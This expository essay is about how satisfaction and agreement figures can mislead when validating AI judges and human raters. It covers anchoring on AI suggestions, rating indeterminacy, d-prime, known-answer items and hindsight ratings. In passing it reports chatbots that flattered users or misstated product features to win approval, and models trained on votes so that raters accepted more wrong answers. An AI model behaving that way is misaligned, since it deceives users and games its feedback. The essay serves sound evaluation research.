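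Disagreement among people makes an automated judge look good because its agreement with them is compared with their low agreement with one another. Suppose two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Their agreement is zero, but a machine that answers at random is certain to agree with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a labeler that chose at random and found that, when enough of the items were uncertain, it appeared to match people better than they matched one another.

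The second row is a little unfair to the judge. The alpha among the people is 1.00 by definition, because the row contains only items on which they were unanimous, and a sixth person would also have disagreed with some of those labels. In every row, though, comparing the judge with the majority raises its figure, because the majority label is less noisy than one person's. The fairest comparison would be between the judge and a person whose label wasn't used to sort the items. Even so, items on which five people agree and the judge does not are a good place to look for errors.

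Petrova and Burden could apply the same method to their scores. People's scores varied little for clear failures (standard deviation 0.33) and much more for borderline conversations (1.01). Comparing the judge with people separately for each group would show whether the judge's scores differ from people's on clear failures, where people nearly all agree, or only on borderline conversations, where people also disagree with each other.

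Splitting the items is less helpful for matters of taste, where people may disagree because they want different things. For these, Elangovan and colleagues group items by their median human rating and compare the distribution of human scores in each group with the distribution of the judge's scores. In their test on the coherence of news summaries, people's median rating was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries, but one AI judge, Mistral Large 2, almost never gave a 5 and never gave a 1. Like the judge in *TO-Agents*, it stayed near the middle of the scale. A group's scores can look right overall even if the judge has badly misjudged a few of its items, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend using this method together with a separate figure for the items on which people agree.

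## Agreement created by the rating procedure

Sorting items by how much people vary works only if their labels reflect what they thought. Two common procedures make labels more alike than the raters' opinions. Evaluators may ask raters for one answer when they would accept several, or show them an AI's answer before they judge. (The AI annotators in Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT logs, who agreed more after reading a shared summary, were in a similar position.)

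### One answer where several are defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a single rater may consider more than one rating correct. They call this rating indeterminacy, which is different from disagreement between raters. If one person is sure that a joke is offensive and another is sure that it isn't, they disagree, but neither finds the rating indeterminate. If both think that either verdict is reasonable, the rating is indeterminate even though they don't disagree.

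Most evaluators use forced choice, in which raters pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has two possible results under forced choice but three with response sets: yes, no, or both.

The missing third result matters because nobody can recover it from the forced answers alone. Suppose that 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it not toxic. Write β for the share of the 70% who would also have accepted "toxic". Then

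share of raters who accept "toxic" = 30% + β × 70%

The share of raters who would accept the label "toxic" is 30% if β is 0 and 51% if β is 0.3. A website that hides comments when most raters would accept that label should therefore show the comment in the first case and hide it in the second, although the forced answers are identical.

### Two raters and two AI judges

Suppose Ruth and Tom label the same 100 comments. Both call the same 20 toxic and the other 80 not toxic, so their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1. Ruth thinks each of her labels is the only acceptable answer. Tom thinks 20 of the 80 could go either way, and he picks "not toxic" only because he has to pick something. So Tom considers 40 of the comments at least arguably toxic, while Ruth considers only 20 to be.

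Suppose a company uses Tom's labels to choose between two AI judges. Judge A accepts exactly the answers that Ruth accepts. Judge B accepts exactly the answers that Tom accepts, but picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same forced answer as Tom | 100% | 80% |
| Kappa with Tom, forced answers | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Same response set as Tom | 80% | 100% |
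| Comments at least arguably toxic (Tom: 40) | 20 | 40 |

By forced choice, Judge A is perfect. But if the company wants to catch everything that Tom considers arguably toxic, Judge A misses half of it and Judge B misses nothing. Forced choice has hidden a difference between Tom and Judge A, and created one between Tom and Judge B. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the problem lies in the answers themselves. (If the company wanted to remove only the clear cases and asked for a single answer, Judge A would be the better choice.)

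### The cost of choosing the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models as judges. They selected the best judge according to each of several agreement measures, then checked how well each selected judge decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had some property, such as factual consistency. Standard validation with forced choice selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

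For response sets, the researchers compared the share of people who would accept each option with the share of the judge's repeated answers that accepted it. They squared these differences, added the squares for each item, and averaged the totals over items. In the example with Tom, this gives 0.20 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B, so the company would choose Judge B.

The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second answer. The datasets contained only people's forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the response sets using different values of β. They took the range of values from the AI judges, which they could ask for both forced answers and response sets. Nobody measured how often the human raters would have accepted a second answer, so the usual loss in practice is unknown.

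But the AI judges differed from one another. In an earlier version of the paper, β for judging the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. These differences could distort a ranking even if people never accepted a second answer. One agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first for fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best.

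Evaluators still have good reasons to use forced choice. It produces one label per item, which is easy to count and compare with older datasets. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that response sets may demand more thought from raters and therefore cost more. If a question has one right answer, making raters choose does no harm, and some raters who were allowed to tick both boxes might do so just to avoid deciding.

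Evaluators can also avoid most of the extra work of collecting response sets. In the experiments, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced answer and a response set, were enough to estimate β and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Where only forced answers exist, evaluators can compare the full distribution of human votes with the judge's instead of using only the majority vote. One measure of this kind did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option avoids much of the problem.

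### Showing raters the AI's answer first

In the other procedure, usually used to save labor, a language model labels the items and people review its labels instead of labeling the items themselves. The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three chose it.

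One group of annotators worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list, one as a list identified as coming from AI, and one as highlighted options in the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose a label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
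| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They felt more confident with suggestions and thought they understood the task better, but their performance on test questions, which checked only basic understanding, did not change significantly.

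The suggestions also changed how common one motive appeared to be in the conversations. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated, with 4 occurrences. With GPT-4's list, it had 19 and tied for second place. Although people had reviewed both sets of labels, a health department could draw quite different conclusions from them.

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with comments about the housing market. The same people first labeled one set of comments on their own and then corrected a model's labels for another set. They agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in the same way between the two sets, so the comments themselves are less likely to explain the change.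 But the annotators also had more practice by the second round, which alone can raise agreement.

### Scoring an AI judge against labels it helped to produce

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the crowd's labels as correct and scored the models against them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For the theme of health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, went from an average of 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions instead. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose only because the human labels changed.

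A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose that annotators adopt the AI's answer without thinking on a share *a* of items and judge the rest on their own. Then

agreement with suggestions = a + (1 − a) × agreement without suggestions

The first term, *a*, does not depend on the AI's accuracy, because an item counts as a success for the AI whenever people copy its answer, right or wrong. The table assumes yes-or-no labels, independent errors, people who are right 80% of the time on their own, and *a* = 0.5.

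| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree, without → with suggestions | 62% → 81% | 74% → 87% |
| Two people agree, without → with suggestions | 68% → 73% | 68% → 79% |
| Person is right, without → with suggestions | 80% → 75% | 80% → 85% |

Both kinds of agreement rise in both columns, but the labels get worse in one and better in the other. A researcher who validates an AI judge this way will report a higher score even if the procedure made the labels worse. A majority vote doesn't remove the circularity, because all the voters saw the same suggestion.

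Using one model for the suggestions and another as the judge may not remove this effect either. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.62, well above either model's agreement with unassisted people. Labels influenced by GPT-4 may therefore overstate Llama's performance too, though the experiment did not test this.

### When suggestions help

The unassisted labels can't be assumed correct, because a crowdworker who has to consider 20 themes in under a minute will miss some. GPT-4 may have been right about many of the themes that people left out, so some of the changes towards its labels could have been corrections. A comparison with labels from tired crowdworkers can't show which changes were corrections, but the community workers who wrote the list of themes would be well placed to judge.

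In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model caught a mistake by annotators who had labeled more than 10,000 items for what they revealed about the speaker. The annotators had missed that the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that models are better as assistants to human annotators than as replacements.

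Suggestions can also save time, though they didn't for Schroeder's crowdworkers. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a pilot study with 18 people who labeled segments of video, suggestions cut the average time by 23%. The annotators became more consistent, but their labels matched a human consensus about as well as before. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardized where each segment began and ended. If people differ by half a second over when a hand wave starts, having them all use the same moment does little harm.

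*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small research team's test of whether to show annotators a model's labels. Two annotators checked the model's labels for the emotions that 40 pieces of text might evoke, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing them. The test was sensible but weak, because the annotators had no written definitions of the emotions and may have learned how to apply them from the model's labels before working without those labels.

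But people become less accurate when a model suggests a wrong label, according to evidence cited in *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of labeling in educational research. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes this worse in an experiment with 2,784 people, who checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The task had correct answers, so the researchers could count the errors people left uncorrected and the correct figures they changed.

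People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favored automation, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. But it suggests that careless raters, whom suggestions are supposed to help, may also check them carelessly.

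Beck and colleagues also cite older research in which annotators made fairly random errors when they worked alone and more systematic errors when they corrected a machine's labels. Averaging across annotators removes only random errors, so a procedure that reduces the number of errors can still make a large panel's combined labels worse.

### Whether a label improved or only moved

To find out whether AI suggestions improve labels, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without a suggestion, and which answer was right. Suppose someone labels 100 yes-or-no items alone and gets 80 right. After seeing the AI's answers, they change 18 labels to match, which raises their agreement with the AI by 18 percentage points whether or not the changes are correct. They end up with 86 right if 12 of the changes fix errors and 6 spoil correct labels, but only 74 right if those numbers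 are reversed.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to see suggestions or not, use items with known answers, and include some wrong suggestions. If people adopted wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, they would only be copying, but if they adopted the right ones and rejected most of the wrong ones, the suggestions would be helping them think. If there is no answer key, experts can compare the original and revised labels without knowing which is which or what the AI suggested.

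Some researchers have started to collect annotators' own answers before showing them a model's, as *WhoSaidIt* did. In a pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), which traces the earlier work that a scientific discovery depended on, annotators who used AI first drafted their own analysis. Pairs with and without AI assistance agreed about equally often, with averages from 69% to 78%, so there was no sign of the jump in agreement that Schroeder and colleagues found. But the assisted annotators also used different models from one another, which would have made them less likely to converge on the same suggestion.

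In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), human reviewers see conflicting answers from two models instead of a single suggestion. This makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, but it doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, because there is no conflict to review.

The simplest protection when validating an AI judge is to hide its labels from the people who check it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had a second expert label 100 answers without seeing the first expert's labels or the AI judge's. On items where the experts agreed, the judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time for most labels. But it matched them only 44.9% of the time on a four-option label for what the model did with its original claim. Merging the four options into "kept" and "dropped" raised the figure to 85.2%. The judge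 could usually tell whether a model had abandoned its claim, but was unreliable about the finer distinctions.

When an item has more than one reasonable label, an AI suggestion may change which one an annotator picks without making the label better or worse. An annotator who thinks an excerpt could count as either "stress" or "resilience" can honestly accept whichever one the AI proposes. Agreement then rises and the theme counts change, although no annotator has changed their mind. Researchers could identify these items by asking annotators for every label they would accept before showing them the AI's suggestion.

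## What the cases share and which checks expose the problem

Schroeder and colleagues could measure the influence of GPT-4's suggestions only because another group of annotators had worked without them. In the other cases, researchers similarly used other evidence to find what a satisfaction or agreement figure had missed.

| Case | Surface figure | What it missed | Likely reason | What revealed it |
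|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model | It flattered users and agreed too readily | Users liked the agreement or did not notice it | Testers who knew the intended behavior, then wider use |
| Four personas (Naveed and Fain) | Lowest satisfaction with the objective persona | It kept the most correct answers under pressure | Users cared about tone or agreement and had little chance to judge accuracy | A separate test with known answers |
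| Product descriptions (Morabito and colleagues) | Opinions improved when the model met expectations | The quality of the work depended on the real model | Users judged the model against what they had expected | Pairing every model with every description |
| ChatGPT logs (Potts and Sudhof) | No complaint in 79% of failures | The failures themselves | Some users missed the error and others left without a word | AI annotators who looked for other signs of failure |
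| Developers (Becker and colleagues) | An estimated 20% saving of time | Tasks took 19% longer | Nobody did the same task twice | Random assignment and time records |
| Search Arena (Miroyan and colleagues) | More votes for answers with more citations | Irrelevant citations won almost as many votes as supporting ones | Voters probably did not open the cited pages | Checking the pages against the claims |
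| Screen for new evidence (Botas and colleagues) | 92% agreement between an AI judge and people | They had no flags in common | Flags were rare | The full table of counts |
| Labels with AI suggestions (Schroeder and colleagues) | Annotators chose 81–87% of GPT-4's labels | Others chose only 40% of them unprompted | Annotators followed the suggestions | A group that saw no suggestions |

In seven of the eight cases, looking more closely at the same ratings would not have been enough to expose the problem. The exception is the screen for new evidence, where signs of the problem were already in the data but percent agreement hid them.

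### Three reasons for a misleading figure

In some cases, people could not see the error. A developer can't compare the task they did with the version they never did, and a voter can't tell from a link alone whether the page supports the claim. Trying harder doesn't help much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people less likely to suspend judgment, yet raised their confidence. Higher stakes reduced the rise in confidence but had no detectable effect on the loss of accuracy. People in this position need more information, such as a source, a test result or news of what happened next.

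In other cases, people may see the flaw but care more about something else. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people describing what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, yet their own participants were least satisfied with the persona that put accuracy first. These results are consistent if people want both truth and courtesy. More information would not change such a rating, so the remedy is to ask about each quality separately and decide which one matters for the purpose.

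Evaluators can often tell these two causes apart by pointing out the error to the rater and asking them to rate the output again. If the rating falls, the rater had missed the error or underestimated it. If it stays the same, they probably cared about something else.

Finally, the raters may have judged well, but the statistic or the procedure obscured their judgments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders. When the researchers replaced the individual coders with their majority vote, Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.08 on average, though the texts and the models' labels stayed the same. This cause is usually the easiest to fix. Evaluators can publish the full counts, collect labels independently and accept several labels where more than one is defensible.

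A single case can have more than one cause. Some of the ChatGPT users who gave no feedback had probably noticed the failure. A more convenient feedback button might have recorded their opinion, but it would not have helped detect the failure among users who believed the wrong answer.

### Known-answer items and d-prime

The most direct test of discrimination uses known-answer items, whose quality the evaluator has established beforehand. The procedure has four steps:

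1. Collect some answers that are certainly good and some that are certainly bad.
2. Mix them with ordinary answers, so that raters don't know which ones are tests.
3. Calculate the *hit rate*, the share of good answers that raters approve, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of bad answers that they approve.
4. Convert both rates to z-scores and subtract:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

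Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28.

The formula for d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory. Each answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, and the rater approves the answer if that impression is above some threshold. The impressions from good answers form one bell curve and those from bad answers form another. If the curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A lenient rater has a lower threshold and approves more answers of both kinds, but d′ stays the same.

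Suppose that two groups rate a set of answers, half of them good:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers approved | 90% | 80% |
| Bad answers approved | 70% | 80% |
| All answers approved | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0 |
| Share of approved answers that are good | 56% | 50% |

Both groups approve 80% of the answers, but Group B's approval carries no information about whether an answer is good. Group A's judgment is also unimpressive, since raters with a d′ of 0.76 would pick the good answer over a bad one shown beside it only about 70% of the time.

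Once an evaluator knows the two rates, they can use them to interpret ratings of new output:

approval rate = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × share of good answers

If Group A approves 84% of a new batch, about 70% of the batch is good (0.70 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.84). An error of one percentage point in the approval rate changes this estimate by five points. For Group B, the formula gives an approval rate of 80% whatever the batch contains.

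The same calculation works for AI systems. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave way when a user disputed their answer, counting a concession as a hit if the user was right and a false alarm if the user was wrong. When users claimed authority, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 56% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, it conceded to 83% and 21%, but d′ was 1.72 in both conditions. Persistence lowered the model's threshold for conceding without making it worse at telling good objections from bad ones.

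Threshold and discrimination can be separated only approximately. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to tell AI-written texts from human ones and were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers left room for movement in both directions, and d′, the measure of discrimination, changed reliably in three of them. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models over 168,000 trials and found that the two bell curves had unequal widths. When the widths differ, d′ depends partly on the threshold, so it is a poor way to compare a strict rater with a lenient one. Evaluators can instead collect graded ratings and calculate how often a good answer scores higher than a bad one.

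Raters who approve every good answer cause another problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) mentions standard corrections for extreme rates. A common one adds 0.5 to each approval count and 1 to each item total, so 20 approvals out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

Most of the effort in making known-answer items goes into establishing the answers. Small sets also give imprecise results. With 50 good and 50 bad answers, each judged once, Group A's d′ of 0.76 has a margin of error of about ±0.6. With 200 of each, the margin is about ±0.3. A more serious weakness is that planted errors may differ from natural ones. Raters who catch a wrong date may still miss a misread contract, and their d′ would then overstate how well they detect natural errors.

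### Pairs that differ in one respect

A low d′ shows that raters approve many bad answers, but it doesn't show why. To find out, an evaluator can write matched pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. In a correctness pair, one answer might say that ethanol boils at 78°C and the other at 87°C. In a style pair, both answers contain the same facts, but one has headings and a more assured tone. The evaluator shows each rater one answer from a pair, chosen at random.

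The average rating gap within correctness pairs shows how much correctness matters to the raters, and the gap within style pairs does the same for style. In the two-ingredient model, these gaps would reveal the weights of 0.3 for quality and 0.8 for surface appeal, which agreement figures can't separate. The experiments that lengthened an explanation without changing the answer used style pairs.

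An alarming result can be hard to interpret when the answers being compared aren't matched. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. The two kinds of answer presumably also differed in length, tone and detail, so participants may have missed the errors or rewarded a fuller reply. Comparing ratings of the inaccurate answers with ratings of corrected but otherwise unchanged copies would have helped to show which.

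The pairs are easy to write, especially with a language model's help, but someone has to check that each edit changed only what was intended. If different people rate each version, estimating the gap to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes roughly 770 ratings per version. Style and content are also hard to separate completely, since removing "probably" from a sentence makes it sound more confident but can also make a true claim false.

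### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Evaluators can rule out copying by recording people's own verdicts before showing them the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two procedures on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. In one, people saw an AI's recommendation before making their final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The independent procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

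The independent procedure seems to have done better mainly because the tiebreakers sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.43. The tiebreakers, who had not seen the advice, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48. These rough calculations from pooled figures suggest that the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling right from wrong. When the AI was wrong, the independent procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice.

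Independence is therefore more clearly useful for measurement than for improving people's judgment. It also requires more labor. Berger and colleagues needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* worked more slowly without the model's labels. The procedure also requires people who can do the task. Unaided participants recognized fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, and on that task the independent procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

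These results have two limits when applied to chatbots. Berger and colleagues assembled their pairs from decisions that people had already made, so nobody tried the procedure live. Much of the advice also came from programs that sort cases into categories, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some right and some wrong.

### Expert review with time and sources

An expert review can reveal errors that ordinary users can't realistically find. The evaluator draws a random sample of output, including answers that users liked, and gives it to two experts without the users' ratings or any AI verdict. Each expert checks every answer independently, with access to sources, and records every error and the evidence for it. The evaluator then compares their findings with users' ratings of the same answers to get a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for real output instead of planted errors.

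The random sample matters because experts who see only the answers that users complained about will never find the silent failures. It is also expensive, since two experts who each spend 20 minutes per answer on 200 answers need about 133 hours in total. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the consensus of several experts as the current gold standard but too expensive to use at scale. Experts can check a small sample to measure the error rates of cheaper raters, then leave the rest to those raters.

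Hosking and colleagues found errors that their paid raters had missed, which suggests that careful checking helps. But they did not give the same reviewers different amounts of time, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from time and how much from expertise.

Experts can also share a bias. If lawyers all prefer cautious advice, for instance, their agreement partly reflects professional habit. Asking them for evidence for each error they report helps, because another person can check a cited statute more easily than an overall score.

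### Ratings after the consequences are known

A user who can't recognize bad advice at first may recognize it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the products' features, but participants had to ask it about them.

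Each participant used one of two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3. The researchers had trained one version on feedback given right after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. Another language model played the customer during training for both versions. The human participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product.

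| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it.

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left people much worse off. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 after participants learned the outcome suggests that they hadn't known about the errors. If they had known and valued the chatbot's manner more, their ratings should have changed little.

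However, immediate ratings did correlate significantly with the benefit to the user for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback. The reported p-value implies a correlation of about 0.34 if each chatbot had 100 users. For the other chatbot, the correlation was close to zero. The same rating question therefore appears to have been somewhat informative for a more truthful assistant but almost uninformative for one trained to please. In one example, an older Llama model trained on immediate feedback said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

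Delayed ratings worked well here because the outcome was quick, clear and free of luck, which real outcomes often aren't. A sound investment can lose money in a market crash, for example, and the user may blame the adviser. Companies also have to wait for the outcome and persuade users to come back, and those who return may not be typical. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but the ratings can mislead if the simulation is inaccurate.

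Delayed ratings also miss some errors. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good product never found out. Delayed ratings therefore detect bad purchases better than missed opportunities.

### Why agreement needs an outside anchor

Known answers, expert evidence and consequences all come from outside the ratings. Agreement can't replace them because it is calculated from the ratings alone. A panel judging 1,000 answers might approve the accurate ones, or it might approve the long ones. The record of its verdicts could be identical in both cases, and any statistic calculated from that record alone would then have the same value. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about the answers themselves.

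Vossler and colleagues worked out how much one can learn from an AI judge's scores without correct labels. If the scores have only two levels, the judge can often rank models correctly, provided it approves good answers more often than bad ones and makes the same kinds of errors with every model. A model that gets more approvals then has more good answers, although nobody knows how many.

With three or more levels, even the order can be impossible to determine, however many answers the judge scores. Suppose that it scores two models from 1 to 3:

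| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 25%, 45% | 10%, 70%, 20% |
| True average if the judge is always right | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| True average if the judge gives a 2 to 40% of answers that deserve a 1 | 1.95 | 2.03 |

Model X is better if the judge is always right, but Model Y is better if the judge is too generous to bad answers. The evaluator could settle the question by checking how often the judge gives a 2 to answers known to deserve a 1, but not by simply collecting more scores.

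A shared bias can also put models in the wrong order with two levels, because it makes the judge treat models differently. Suppose half of one model's answers are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, or 80% overall. Only 40% of a second model's answers are good, but because it writes more confidently, the judge approves 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The second model gets 86% approval and ranks first. If confident writing sways every judge on the panel equally, they will all agree on this ranking.

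### Anchors without a correct answer

Many requests have no single correct answer, but evaluators can still check ratings against outside evidence. The simplest way is to verify the parts of a response that are either right or wrong. For example, evaluators can't prove that a plan for a weekend in Rome is the best one, but they can check whether each museum is open when the plan schedules a visit.

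Evaluators can also damage an answer on purpose, for instance by deleting the instruction on when to add the eggs from a recipe. They only need to know that the damaged copy is worse, not how good the original was. If raters give both the same score, they aren't reading closely enough to judge recipes. This tests whether raters notice large defects, but it is weak evidence of whether they can rank two competent recipes.

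Logical consistency can serve as a weaker check. Botas and colleagues tested their AI judges on series of claims in which one implies another. If the US economy grows by more than 5% in 2027, it also grows by more than 3%, so an answer can't reasonably express more confidence in the first claim than in the second. The judges' median estimates respected this order in all 20 series. But a judge that gave every claim a probability of 50% would also pass this test, as well as the test that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Consistency tests can therefore expose a bad judge, but passing them doesn't establish that a judge is good.

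The researchers guarded against this with 100 claims whose status was already clear. They ranged from "The Sun orbits the Earth" to the claim that the number of stars in the observable universe is odd, for which nobody has any evidence. The median estimate fell in the expected range in 96.5% of 200 trials, whereas a judge that always estimated 50% would have failed most of them.

For matters of opinion, the best standard may be the judgment of the people whose opinion counts. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, from tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. They treat disagreement on the first kind as error but consider some disagreement on the second kind useful information to keep.

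They also retell a cautionary story about UCLA researchers who classified violence on television. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded. But the coders' labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would accept. A random sample of viewers, asked without elaborate rules, would have agreed with one another less but been a better guide to what viewers consider violent.

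The choice of anchor limits what an evaluation can show. A rubric written by physicians can support the claim that a chatbot's advice meets medical standards, but not the claim that patients understand it. Evidence of understanding has to come from the patients, perhaps by asking them to explain what they would do next.

### When satisfaction and agreement are informative

Agreement is good evidence when raters have different sources of error. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that an unaided person and the AI gave the same answer in about two thirds of cases. When they agreed, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the AI and 69% for the person across all cases. Shared mistakes kept that figure slightly below the 88% or so expected if their errors had been unrelated, but agreement still made an answer considerably more likely to be correct.

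User satisfaction is useful evidence on matters of taste, and it can also be evidence of correctness if the user can check the result. This may explain why complaints about code were more visible in the ChatGPT logs and why Claude users gave lower ratings to conversations that showed signs of regret, although neither study tested this directly.

In the favorable cases, raters can observe the quality they are rating and judge it before an AI or another rater influences them. Good and bad items are both common enough for the ratings to show a difference between them. It also helps if nobody has trained the system to win the same ratings. This last condition is hard to meet for commercial chatbots because developers use feedback to improve them.

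So an evaluator can't measure raters' error rates once and keep relying on them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted many more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained on a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. A company that kept using the earlier error rate would have mistaken much of the rise in approval for an improvement. After each round of training, it would need new known-answer items from the updated model's output.
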